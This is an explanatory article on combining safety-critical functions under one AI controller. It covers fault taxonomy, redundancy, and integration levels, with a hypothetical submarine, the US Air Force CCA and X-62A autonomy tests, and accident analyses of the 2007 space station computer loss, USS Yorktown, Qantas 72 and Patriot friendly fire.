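# Putting several safety-critical functions under one AI controller: failure modes and verification methods

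## What does it mean to put several safety-critical functions under one controller?

A function is safety-critical if losing it or performing it wrongly can kill people or destroy the vehicle or plant that relies on it. Examples include holding a spacecraft's attitude and keeping the air in a sealed cabin breathable. The controller is the system that reads the sensors and decides what the actuators (valves, motors, rudders, switches) do. Aircraft designers traditionally gave each major function its own controller, so that if one failed, the others kept working. Later they began to move several functions onto shared computers. With AI, one trained model could make the decisions for several functions at once. Such a model is a learned controller, because its behaviour comes wholly or partly from training rather than from rules that programmers wrote.

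Putting several functions under one controller changes which of them can fail together. Engineers developed most of the terms for this problem while working on conventional computers, and those terms apply to AI with a few adjustments.

### The control loop and the ways it fails

A controller works in a loop. In a sealed cabin, for example, a sensor measures carbon dioxide. When the reading exceeds a limit, the controller speeds up a fan that drives air through the scrubber, a chemical filter that removes the gas. When the sensor registers a lower concentration, the controller slows the fan. The loop can break at the sensor, the decision or the actuator (here, the fan motor), and the crew may not be able to tell which, because a jammed sensor, a bad program and a burnt-out motor can all leave the fan idle.

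Engineers separate the cause of such a breakdown from its effects. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) describes a chain from fault to error to failure. A fault is the cause, such as a worn memory cell or a wrong line of code. An error is the incorrect internal state that the fault produces. A failure occurs when the service the system delivers to the outside is incorrect. In the cabin, a worn memory cell (the fault) changes the stored carbon dioxide limit to ten times its proper value (the error), and the fan stays off while the gas builds up (the failure). A fault does not always lead to a failure. It can lie dormant until a particular input activates it, and the program may overwrite an error before anything uses it.

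Their definition of failure also covers a system that meets its specification when the specification describes the function badly. This matters for learned controllers, which can do the wrong thing even when the hardware works perfectly. The hardware tradition has a narrower focus. *Failure-Tolerant Avionics for Crewed Space Systems* (Hodson, Loveless and colleagues, 2024), a NASA guide to the onboard electronics of crewed vehicles, concentrates on faults with physical causes such as wear and radiation, and treats design defects mainly as something that can make several components fail together.

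The same guide distinguishes loss of a function, which is its unexpected absence, from malfunction, which is its wrong or untimely performance. Malfunction includes spurious action, where a function operates when nothing called for it. A spacecraft that loses attitude control drifts, but one whose attitude control malfunctions during docking can hit the other vehicle in less than a minute. Hodson and colleagues complain that designers sometimes analyse only loss, the less severe case, and overlook inadvertent activation.

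Protecting a controller against wrong commands can make it more likely to stop working. For example, a self-checking pair consists of two computers that compare their outputs and stop sending commands when they disagree. This makes wrong commands rarer, but a breakdown in either computer now stops both. Whether this is safer depends on whether the function is more dangerous when it stops or when it acts on wrong commands.

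### How one failure becomes several

A cascading failure starts in one part and spreads to others. A generator trips, the cooling pump it powers stops, and the engine overheats. In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, when a component that supplies a service fails, its failure is an external fault for the component that uses the service, and the chain from fault to failure starts again there.

In a common-cause failure, several supposedly independent parts fail from one shared cause, as when the same programming mistake halts three identical computers at once. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) lists design and manufacturing deficiencies, maintenance errors, natural phenomena and unintended cascading effects among the possible causes in its nuclear safety and security glossary, so in practice the term overlaps with cascading failure. The distinction is still useful because a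 barrier between two parts can stop a cascade but can't protect against a mistake that both parts already contain.

Engineers divide a system into fault containment regions, which are sets of parts that a single fault can disable together, such as a processor card and the peripheral cards that share its power supply. Hodson and colleagues give a rule for any set of functions whose simultaneous failure could result in losing the crew or the mission. If the system must survive *f* failures, those functions must occupy at least *f* + 1 regions, so surviving one failure requires at least two. The rule applies even when losing any one of the functions seems harmless, since losing navigation and communication together can be far worse than losing either alone.

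The count is meaningful only if the regions fail independently. Regions are not independent if they share software, hardware designs, a physical space that one fire can fill, or external supplies such as power or clock signals.

Redundancy means having more than one component able to do the same job. The NASA guide gives the example of a lander with three laser altimeters, which send their readings to three flight computers. The computers exchange the readings in two rounds to make sure they hold identical data, then use the middle value, so readings of 100, 102 and 900 metres give 102. One bad altimeter cannot push the result outside the range of the two good ones. However, two altimeters with the same calibration mistake can. Diversity addresses that weakness by making redundant components differ in design. For example, a radar altimeter added alongside the lasers might keep working in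 dust that blocks the lasers.

### Why designers combine functions

Traditionally, each function has its own computer, an arrangement called a federated architecture. In an integrated architecture, several functions share computers, software or a decision-maker. Rushby (1999), in *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures*, says a great advantage of the federated design is that a fault in one function rarely reaches another, because the functions share so little.

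Giving each function its own controller duplicates hardware. By Rushby's count, the major functions of a large airliner could use as many as 50 processors, and each one adds cost, weight, power consumption, cooling and maintenance. Because each processor serves only one function, working processors can't take over from a failed one, and a single failure can keep the aircraft on the ground. An integrated architecture can pool processors and assign them where they are needed, although the systems of 1999 could do so only at start-up, not in flight. On vessels where people monitor each system separately, a common controller could also allow a smaller crew.

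Better coordination is another motive for combining functions, and it is itself a safety argument. In the aircraft that Rushby describes, the autothrottle managed engine thrust and the autopilot managed pitch, the angle of the nose. Thrust and pitch affect each other in flight, but no higher function coordinated the two systems. If a gust slowed the aircraft, the autothrottle added thrust, which disturbed the flight path. The autopilot then moved the nose to restore the path, which changed the speed again. In turbulence, the two systems could disturb each other until the ride and the accuracy became unacceptable. Manufacturers reduced the problem on newer aircraft only after difficult and costly development. Rushby also attributes many of the operating modes that have confused pilots to this separation, and he connects such confusion with fatal crashes.

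He offers this as an analysis rather than a measured result, but it deserves weight because separation has its own dangers. Still, the argument does not justify every kind of integration. Thrust and pitch need a common authority because each constantly alters the other, but thrust and cabin air do not interact in that way. Coordination also does not require a learned model, since programmers can write a coordinating function as ordinary rules.

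### Three degrees of integration

People use "integrated" for three arrangements that carry quite different risks. They can occur together in one vehicle.

With shared hardware, each function keeps its own computer and program, but the computers share a power supply, cabinet, cooling or network. Faults can spread between functions by physical routes. In an example from Hodson and colleagues, a damaging overvoltage on one power line can disable three fault containment regions unless two of them are protected against it. Engineers can look for these routes on a wiring diagram or in the compartment itself.

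On a shared platform, the functions run as separate programs on one computer and operating system. A faulty program can then monopolise the processor, overwrite another program's memory or send commands to another program's actuators. Partitioning, a set of hardware and software barriers between programs, is meant to prevent this. *Modular Certification* (Rushby, 2001) explains that even with perfect partitioning, a faulty program can still supply wrong data to other programs or do its own job wrongly.

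Rushby's example is an engine controller and the controller of a thrust reverser, the device that redirects an engine's thrust to slow an aircraft after landing. The reverser's program may use data from the engine controller, but it can check whether the data are fresh and intact, and do something safe if they are not. Engineers can therefore write down what each program may assume about the other, including how the other behaves after it has failed. They can then examine whether a failure in one program would degrade the other, and whether that would in turn make the first program worse. Rushby calls this sequence a domino effect.

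With a shared decision-maker, one model takes in the readings for all the functions and issues all the commands. The engine and the reverser no longer have separate programs, so there is no interface between them where checks could be made. Partitioning can protect the model from other software on the same computer, but it can't separate the functions inside the model. Checks have to be made on the readings that go in or the commands that come out, where a runtime monitor can override the controller near a safety limit. A designer could instead train a separate model for each function and restrict what the models exchange, but that would be a shared platform running learned programs rather than a shared decision-maker.

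The number of computers in a vehicle doesn't reliably show whether its functions share a decision-maker. If a designer installs one model on three computers in separate compartments, the vehicle can survive a fire in any one compartment. But the three copies contain the same flaws, so they would tend to make the same mistake when given the same readings. The model is therefore a common cause of failure, even though the computers are in three separate fault containment regions. The shared decision-maker is the main concern here because the usual methods of keeping functions apart are least effective against its failures.

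### A submarine with one controller

On a hypothetical crewed submarine, a single learned controller runs the propulsion, the sonar (which detects other vessels and obstacles by sound), the weapons and the atmosphere control. These functions have different safety requirements.

| Function | What the controller reads and commands | Effect of loss | Effect of malfunction | What safety requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
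| Propulsion | Reads shaft speed, temperatures and pressures; commands motors, pumps and throttle | The vessel cannot drive itself upward or away from danger | Unordered speed near the seabed or another ship; damage to the power plant | Thrust when the crew needs it, with the plant inside its limits |
| Sonar | Reads underwater microphones; commands sound pulses and the processing of echoes | The crew cannot detect ships or obstacles | A missed or false contact; a pulse that reveals the vessel's position | An accurate picture of the surroundings, and a warning when the picture is unreliable |
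| Weapons | Reads target data, launch orders and weapon status; commands arming and launch | The vessel cannot defend itself | Spurious arming or launch; launch at the wrong target | No arming or launch without a valid human order |
| Atmosphere control | Reads oxygen, carbon dioxide and other gases; commands oxygen supply, scrubbers and fans | The air becomes unbreathable over hours | Excess oxygen, which feeds fires; false readings that hide a poisonous mixture | Continuous operation, and gas readings that the crew can check independently |

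Weapons control and atmosphere control need different responses to a suspected fault. A weapons controller that detects a fault in itself should normally stop, because in most circumstances a torpedo that stays in its tube harms nobody aboard. Atmosphere control has to keep running or hand over to something that will. A single controller that responds to all its suspected faults in the same way would therefore be wrong for at least one of the two functions. The designers need a way to stop the weapons function while the air supply continues, which Avižienis and colleagues would call a partial failure, because some services end and others go on. A federated submarine gets much of this from its layout. In a submarine with one model, the designers have to build it in and then show that it still works when the model itself is faulty.

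The functions also differ in how long the crew has to react. A spurious launch leaves almost no time, and a wrong burst of speed near the seabed leaves perhaps seconds. Bad air usually leaves hours, which is plenty of time for someone to detect it with a gas meter and respond with a hand valve. The crew loses that time if its only gas readings come through the failed controller.

Integration would benefit this submarine. Its machinery noise interferes with its sonar, so a controller in charge of both could slow the shaft when listening matters most. But the same connection can also spread mistakes. Suppose the controller misclassifies an echo as an approaching vessel. On a federated submarine, the false contact could still reach the other systems as data, but the weapons program could check it against its own rules before acting. In a single model, the mistaken estimate can affect the motor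 commands, the next sonar pulse and the aim of a torpedo, with no separate program to reject it.

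## How much do AI systems control in real vehicles?

The submarine with a single controller is hypothetical, but the US Air Force is now buying armed jets directed by AI software, so combat aircraft offer a real comparison. None of the aircraft discussed here has one learned model controlling propulsion, sensing, weapons and life support together.

The main programme is Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), a planned fleet of uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters such as the F-35 and take orders from people. In June 2026 the Air Force ordered two types into production, one from General Atomics (prototype YFQ-42A) and one from Anduril (prototype YFQ-44A). It wants 500 aircraft ready for combat by 2032, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. The flights described below were all tests or exercises, so they show what the software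 can do under supervision, not how it performs in combat.

### Mission autonomy and flight autonomy

Each CCA runs two layers of software. Flight autonomy handles basic or preplanned operations, such as taking off, holding a flight path and landing. Mission autonomy decides how to carry out a broad order from a person. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* gives the example of Shield AI's mission package, Hivemind, which the company says can route an aircraft around no-fly zones, avoid obstacles and respond to unexpected conditions.

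Commands pass down through the layers. When a human operator orders a take-off, the mission software sends instructions to the flight software, which flies the aircraft off the runway. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter purchases, describes flight autonomy as "the basic things that make sure that the aircraft flies and it's safe" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA’s AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*.

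The layers connect through a government-owned standard called the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA). Any mission package that follows the standard should work on any aircraft that follows it. The motive is partly commercial. The standard keeps the U.S. Air Force from depending on one supplier, according to its *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*. The Air Force therefore buys the mission software separately from the aircraft. It has six vendors under contract and plans to choose a primary one by summer 2027, according to its *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*.

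The split also has a safety purpose, because vendors can update the mission software often without changing the code that keeps the aircraft in the air. Anduril demonstrated this separation on 24 February 2026, when its YFQ-44A took off and flew to a designated point, where Hivemind became active and completed a series of test tasks. Anduril then switched to its own mission package, Lattice, which completed the same tasks before the aircraft landed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight* takes this sequence from the company's own release. The flight shows that the interface works in normal conditions, but a planned switch is easier than recovering from a mission package that has started to send bad commands.

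In the terms used for the submarine, the CCA has no single decision-maker for everything. Like Rushby's engine and thrust reverser, it has an interface where engineers can place checks. But the interface protects the aircraft more than it protects people nearby. If the flight software rejects manoeuvres that would stall the jet, it can contain some faults in the mission software. It may still accept a gentle turn into the path of a crewed fighter, because that turn is within the jet's limits.

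Part of the mission layer is therefore safety-critical too. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, whose unit develops tactics for the aircraft, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that his team treats the mission software much like a student pilot. Among the first things the team has to establish are whether it can stay in its assigned airspace and whether it can avoid other aircraft. A failure at either could kill people, even if the flight software worked correctly.

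It is harder to tell how much of the mission software is learned. People in the programme call the software an "AI pilot", but the Air Force hasn't said in its contract and architecture announcements which parts are trained models and which are written rules. The CCA is therefore good evidence of how designers divide authority between layers, but weaker evidence of how a learned controller behaves.

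### A crash in the flight layer

A YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off on 6 April 2026. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) says a safety review traced the crash to "an autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". The company changed the software, and flights resumed by 21 May.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* explains that the autopilot is part of flight autonomy. The crash is therefore not evidence against the mission software. But it does show the limits of separating the two, because every mission package on that aircraft depends on the same flight layer. A better package would not necessarily have saved the aircraft. Having a second type of aircraft did help the programme, since airmen kept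 flying the YFQ-44A while the YFQ-42A was grounded.

The cause also points to a link between the software layers that no software boundary can remove, because an aircraft's weight and centre of gravity change when it burns fuel or releases a missile. General Atomics did not link the crash to weapons, but any flight controller for an armed aircraft needs accurate data on what it is carrying. Someone has to check that the layers use the same data. On the CCA, the aircraft manufacturers are responsible for this because they integrate the mission and flight software, according to Mobility Engineering's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*.

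### Who decides to fire

The Air Force requires a human operator to decide whether to release a weapon. It stated this rule in *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026), after a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert in July. Stassis (2026) reported in *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* that the missile was inert and the target was simulated. Before the shot, testers had flown the aircraft with inert missiles attached to study its handling, then checked the data link between the aircraft and the weapon system.

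The rule leaves a good deal to software. The U.S. Air Force says the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence autonomously within limits that a pilot sets. New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch*, a secondary source, gives more detail. It reports that Lattice searched for the target, locked on and computed an intercept course, and that the computer carried out the release after a human supervisor on the ground gave the order to fire.

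Human approval prevents a spurious launch only if the software cannot release the missile without the human command. The Air Force states the requirement for human approval as a principle of the programme, but its announcement does not describe the mechanism that enforces it. A separate electrical switch would be much stronger evidence of enforcement than a line in the mission software.

The other danger is a launch at the wrong target, and the operator's ability to prevent it depends on what they can see. Anduril described the July shot as beyond line of sight. In combat, a person approving such a shot could not check the target by eye. If their only picture came from the software that had selected the target, a mistake in that software could mislead them too. An independent sensor or a second aircraft would make their approval a stronger safeguard.

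Later tests added functions without changing the rule. In October 2026 the pilot of an F-22 fighter sent broad tactical orders to one YFQ-44A, whose software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. By November, Hivemind had flown several CCAs in formation and carried out beyond-visual-range air combat tactics (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). At the end of that month a YFQ-42A fired its first missile, from an internal weapons bay. The Air Force said earlier flights had verified that the aircraft executed "operator commands" precisely (Rogoway, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*).

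Formation flight adds a possible common-cause failure across aircraft if every jet in a group runs the same mission package. The six-vendor contract would allow jets in a group to run different packages, but choosing a primary provider makes that less likely.

### Learned agents on a crewed fighter

The learned part is easier to identify on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that the Air Force uses for research. Unlike a CCA, the X-62A carries people. In February 2026 the manufacturer Lockheed Martin announced that an AI agent had flown the aircraft through missile-evasion manoeuvres. Army Recognition, a defence trade publication, reported that developers had trained the agent extensively in simulation before it controlled the real aircraft.

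In April, testers connected an agent on the X-62A aircraft to a live infrared search-and-track pod, which detects other aircraft by their heat. The agent then manoeuvred the X-62A to intercept a T-38 jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. These are a developer's figures from a planned test, and they do not show how the agent would respond to a failing sensor.

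It is uncertain where the pod's processing ended and the agent's began. Lockheed Martin writes that the agent used "targeting information" from the pod, which suggests that the pod had already processed the image. Kohler, writing for the Air Force's 412th Test Wing, describes agents that took in live infrared sensor data. This matters because a monitor could check the pod's estimate of the target's position against radar, but could not check an estimate that exists only inside the agent.

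In either arrangement, one agent links what the aircraft detects to how it moves. This is closer to the submarine's arrangement than anything clearly documented for the CCA, although it covers fewer functions than the submarine's does. According to AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*, a parallel set of X-62A flights tested safety rules and extra computing hardware meant to keep an autonomous aircraft within operator-set limits.

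The X-62A's history also helps explain why the CCA programme wanted a fixed boundary. In an earlier campaign, AI agents flew the aircraft in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. According to the U.S. Air Force, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. A small research team can manage that pace on one closely watched aircraft, but it would be much harder across hundreds of jets, where each change could require new evidence that every aircraft is still safe to fly.

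### Language models

Jensen wants to question a language model after each flight about what the autonomous system did and why, as human pilots do when they debrief each other. Developers are still working on this capability. The model would explain commands rather than issue them, but it could still affect safety, because a convincing false explanation might lead engineers to change the wrong part of the software.

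The other role is closer to the controls. In *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026), the company MSBAI describes a system in which a language model translates a person's intent into a structured internal format with defined types and units. Narrower learned models then propose actions. A rules engine checks each consequential action against hard limits, and a validated physics model or conventional algorithm makes the final decision. The company has used the design to coordinate teams of 200 aircraft, but only in simulation.

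Grosvenor and colleagues argue that language models should not automate consequential safety decisions, because a model can give wrong answers with high confidence in unfamiliar conditions. They are describing their own product, so their claim that the design solves the problem needs outside testing. Their argument for an independent check is sound, but the check cannot catch every error. If the language model turns "stay north of the river" into "stay south of the river", the resulting route may still be within all physical limits, so the person who gave the order would have to notice the mistake.

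In both cases the language model stays out of direct command. Two examples cannot establish what other developers have tried, particularly outside combat aviation.

### Other vehicles, and the full combination

| System | What the AI software controls | Degree of integration | Who or what can override |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA mission autonomy | Route, tactics and the firing sequence after approval; the learned share is unclear | Directs several functions through a standard interface to separate flight software | A human operator, who alone decides on weapon release |
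| X-62A agent | Manoeuvres based on infrared data | One agent links sensing to motion | The crew aboard |
| GURU | Proposed actions for groups of aircraft, in simulation | Several learned models under shared rules | The rules engine, the validated algorithm and a human supervisor |

Engineers are applying deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, well beyond these aircraft. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists self-driving vehicles, avionics, and uncrewed aerial and underwater vehicles, but this list does not show how much authority the models have. A trained model in an underwater vehicle might only recognise objects on sonar, or it might steer the vehicle.

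End-to-end driving is the clearest design for combining functions in a car. One model handles both perception and motion, turning camera images directly into steering and braking commands. The degree of integration depends on what lies between the model and the wheels. If the model missed a pedestrian, a conventional emergency-braking system with its own radar could still stop the car, unless the model had sole control of the brakes.

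On a spacecraft or in a sealed habitat, the equivalent distinction is between planning and direct control. An AI that schedules power, cooling and air supply can make all three fail together if it cuts power to the wrong equipment. But if each system keeps a simple controller that can reject an unsafe schedule, a bad plan won't necessarily stop the fans. An AI that directly operates the valves and switches removes that protection.

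Commercial aviation has been more cautious. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, AI there is still limited to decision support, and manufacturers would have to satisfy certification rules before it could do more.

Only crewed military vehicles, such as submarines, warships and fighters, could combine all four functions, because uncrewed ships and aircraft need no life support, and ordinary cars and civilian spacecraft carry no weapons. Of the aircraft here, only the X-62A carries a crew. In the reported tests, its agents evaded missiles, dogfought and intercepted aircraft, but did not manage the crew's air supply. Public accounts of US combat aircraft are not enough to determine whether any navy has put more of these functions under AI control on a crewed ship or submarine.

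## What has gone wrong when several functions depended on one control system?

Conventional computers, with no learned model involved, have disabled several functions at once. In June 2007 the International Space Station lost its Russian thrusters and much of its air equipment at the same time. The cruiser USS Yorktown lost propulsion in 1997 after a sailor typed a zero. Qantas flight 72 pitched down twice in 2008 because of false sensor data, and Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft in 2003. The space station is the closest case to the submarine because the same computers controlled both motion and life support in a sealed vehicle.

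### One command line on the space station

The Russian part of the station depended on three central computers, which handled commands, and three terminal computers, which handled navigation. *More Progress Made to Recover Space Station Computers* (Malik, 2007) reports that one working computer in each group was enough, so each group could in principle lose two. The Russian thrusters, an oxygen generator, a carbon dioxide scrubber and the cooling system all needed these computers.

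A power monitor stood between the electrical supply and the computers. If it detected a surge too large for the ordinary filters, it switched the computers off before the surge could damage them. But a single power-off command line led to all three channels, so one false command could switch them all off despite the redundancy.

James Oberg, a former NASA mission controller, reconstructed the failure from internal NASA reports in IEEE Spectrum's *Space Station* (2007). A malfunctioning dehumidifier near the computers frequently switched on and off, releasing surges of water vapour. Cold air from the same machine sometimes chilled the computer cables enough for the vapour to condense. Water settled on the connector pins and corroded them until one command line short-circuited. The short had the same effect as a power-off command, and on 13 June every central and terminal channel lost power.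 Continuity checks confirmed that the command lines were broken, but NASA's investigators wrote only that the damage "presumably" came from the dehumidifier.

The station could no longer fire its Russian thrusters, which it needed to hold steady while the shuttle Atlantis undocked. The oxygen generator, the scrubber and other environmental equipment also stopped, and the module housing the computers warmed to about 27 °C. Lights, fans and communications kept working.

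The crew had time because separately built American gyroscopes held the station's orientation with help from the shuttle's thrusters. These heavy spinning wheels turn the station without using propellant, but they can absorb only a limited amount of momentum, which the Russian thrusters normally removed. SpaceNews reported that managers expected the gyroscopes to reach their limit once Atlantis left, so engineers studied using the engines of docked Soyuz and Progress spacecraft instead. The gyroscopes therefore worked as a backup for days, but over a longer period they depended on the Russian thrusters they were backing up.

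The air supply was less urgent. When Atlantis launched, the station had enough oxygen to last ten people 56 days. Michael Suffredini, NASA's station manager, said nobody at the agency thought they were at risk of losing the station. Oberg wrote that the same failure on the way to Mars would probably have been fatal. Both can be right, because a ship bound for Mars would have no shuttle alongside and no supply craft on the way.

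Finding the cause took much longer than restarting the computers. The shuttle crew had just installed new solar arrays, and the trouble seemed to begin when an astronaut connected a cable there. Russian officials blamed poor-quality power from the arrays. Engineers disconnected cables and scanned the power lines but found nothing seriously abnormal. Three days after the shutdown, Suffredini still favoured a theory about electrical noise from the enlarged structure.

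Meanwhile the cosmonauts had bypassed the power monitor with jumper cables because they assumed it was producing false commands. The cables held the power-off line inactive, and all six computers came back. The crew didn't take the hardware apart until the following weeks, when they found the wet, corroded pins, which electrical probes had missed.

IEEE Spectrum reported that the bypass also left the computers exposed to damage from real surges, although the power supply had settled by then. Suffredini said other overcurrent protection remained in place, but even with that protection, the crew had accepted a greater risk of surge damage to stop false shutdowns.

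The cosmonauts made the permanent repair in August, while a visiting shuttle held the station steady. They replaced the old units and found water droplets and mould behind them. One new cable was 40 centimetres too short, so they kept the old one after checking it for corrosion. They made a thermal barrier from a surplus reference book and tape, then removed the jumper cables. These steps dealt with the damp and the damaged hardware. Giving each computer its own power-off line would also have dealt with the shared weakness.

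Although there were three channels, they belonged to one fault containment region, in the terms used by Hodson and colleagues. The functions also affected each other in a loop, because the cabin dehumidifier damaged the computers, and their shutdown then stopped other air equipment. A wiring diagram would have shown the shared command line but not the cold draught from the dehumidifier.

### A zero in a cruiser's database

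The US Navy used the Yorktown to test its Smart Ship programme, which ran shipboard systems from networked PCs to reduce crew workload and operating costs. One application, the Standard Monitoring Control System, let sailors monitor the engineering and propulsion plant. Its consoles and 27 remote terminal units shared a local network, so both supervision and control of the plant depended on that network.

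On 21 September 1997, a petty officer calibrating a fuel valve on the cruiser USS Yorktown entered a zero into the ship's database, according to GCN's *Navy: Calibration flaw crashed Yorktown LAN* (1998). The software tried to divide by zero. The database overflowed, the consoles and terminal units crashed, and the crew lost control of the propulsion system. GCN's *Software glitches leave Navy Smart Ship dead in the water* (1998) reported that the ship had no propulsion for about two hours and 45 minutes. Much of this account comes from trade press coverage of a memorandum by Vice Admiral Henry Giffin, so the public record is less detailed than an accident investigation would provide.

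Navy officials called the cause human error, which explains how the zero got into the database but not why one value could stop a warship. A zero might also be a valid entry. GCN's *Control-system designers say newer version could have prevented LAN crash* (1998) quotes the objection that a computer should accept a zero without crashing, especially if it represents a closed valve.

GCN reported that, as one remedy, administrators had been trained to bypass a bad data field and change the value. The system's designers said that a newer version of the software could have prevented the crash. A software check is a stronger remedy than training because it doesn't rely on a sailor noticing the mistake in time. A barrier between the database and the propulsion controls would be stronger still, since it could contain bad values that nobody had thought to check for.

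The Navy's operational assessment of the Yorktown in March 1997 found no major deficiencies and recommended the system for other ships. Two days before the failure, the Atlantic Fleet's surface force forwarded a report stating that the ship met all its mission requirements.

### False data on Qantas flight 72

The Airbus A330 has three air data inertial reference units, which measure quantities such as airspeed and angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). Each unit sends data to several aircraft systems, so false data from one can disrupt the autopilot, the crew's warnings and the flight control computers at the same time.

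*In-flight upset* (Australian Transport Safety Bureau, 2011) describes a flight over the Indian Ocean coast of Western Australia on 7 October 2008, during which one unit began sending brief false values. It was probably labelling one measurement as another, such as an altitude as an angle. The unit did not flag the false angles as invalid. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots began receiving many warnings, most of them false.

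The flight control computers compared the three units. They normally used the average of the first two angle-of-attack readings. If either of these differed sharply from the other two units' readings, the computers ignored the new data and used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This worked for a single spike, but if another arrived 1.2 seconds after the first, the computers could treat it as valid.

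Two minutes after the spikes began, the computers pushed the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. A second, weaker dive followed within three minutes. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously, and the pilots diverted to the nearest suitable airfield. The flight control system had kept running but issued wrong commands, so an analysis that considered only loss of the function would have missed the danger.

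The other two units worked normally throughout, so the computers had good readings available when they acted on a bad one. A middle-value rule, like the one in NASA's lander example, would have discarded a single wildly wrong angle reading. The designers' peer reviews, safety assessment, tests and simulations did not reveal the gap in the computers' actual rule, though it is easy to see in hindsight. The ATSB considered that rule generally very effective.

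Airbus first gave pilots a procedure for handling the faulty unit, then redesigned how the flight control computers processed the readings. The unit's manufacturer agreed to improve its self-test. Investigators never established what triggered the spikes, but the new processing rule can protect the aircraft without that knowledge because it applies when the computers accept or reject the data.

### From misclassification to missile launch

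Patriot, a US Army air defence system, detects objects by radar, classifies them by computer and launches missiles to intercept them. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), the system fires in semi-automatic mode only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an Army psychologist whose work on Patriot spanned more than 35 years, warned against routine use of automatic mode long before the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

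On 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The aircraft's flight path matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the crew of the battery believed it was coming straight at them. The British inquiry's report, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004), concluded that the criteria were too broad because programmers had based them on missiles from around the world.

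Identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, should have provided a separate check and saved the Tornado. The aircraft did not answer, most likely because its IFF equipment had lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. The check was also not fully independent of the classification, because the Patriot computer counted a missing answer as one sign of a hostile missile. The IFF failure therefore both supported the wrong classification and removed the evidence against it.

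The crew had few other ways to check the result. Nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture. The British inquiry put the crew's decision time at about one minute, whereas Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, put it at less than ten seconds. Even a minute was short for a crew trained to react quickly and trust the system.

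Commanders then kept the launchers on standby, so that Patriot could not fire until someone brought them to ready. On 2 April the system still shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

There are two accounts of how US missiles shot down the Navy jet. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises US Central Command's findings that two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for a missile and grew more confident because they agreed. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. In this account, the error spread between crews. Agreement between batteries of the same type was weak confirmation because both could misread the same aircraft.

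Hawley attributes the false missile track to radar interference. He writes that the officer in charge ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to hit, its missile homed in on the F/A-18. The launch was a spurious action in the strict sense, because nobody had decided to shoot.

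The evidence does not show which account is correct. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Defense Department, warned that investigators often lacked the data to identify the exact causes of the Patriot incidents. The difference still matters to a designer, because a separate command to fire could have prevented the launch if Hawley is right. If Central Command is right, the operators would have given that command anyway, and only better identification would have helped.

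After the second loss, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This reduced the danger to friendly aircraft, but a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a unit to get approval. The Defense Science Board recommended repairing IFF, improving how air defence systems share data and giving operators more control. The Army also changed its software and training. Yet Hawley reported that friendly-fire errors, and the conditions that produce them, were still too frequent in a later test of new software.

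### Which failures came from integration?

| Accident | Mechanism | How the fault caused harm | Barrier that could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space station, 2007 | Shared resource | One command line removed power from every channel | A separate power-off line for each computer, protected from damp |
| Yorktown, 1997 | Spreading error | One value crashed the database, then the network that propulsion needed | A check on the value, and partitioning between the database and propulsion control |
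| Qantas 72, 2008 | Wrong input accepted | Flight control acted on a false angle | A comparison rule that rejects repeated spikes |
| Patriot, 2003 | Spurious action | A false classification led to weapon release | Independent identification and a separate command to fire |

Integration contributed to these failures to different degrees. The Yorktown is the clearest case, because a data entry mistake need not have affected propulsion at all. On the space station, the power-off line defeated the redundancy, and because the same computers ran the thrusters and air equipment, that one failure caused the loss of several functions.

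Qantas 72 is weaker evidence against combining functions. A dedicated flight control computer would have produced the same error if it had applied the same rule to the same data. Patriot differs because a weapon needs target information, so its designers could not remove the link between sensing and firing, but they could have put better checks on it. A learned controller would be vulnerable to all four mechanisms because it too would need power, a network, sensors and actuators.

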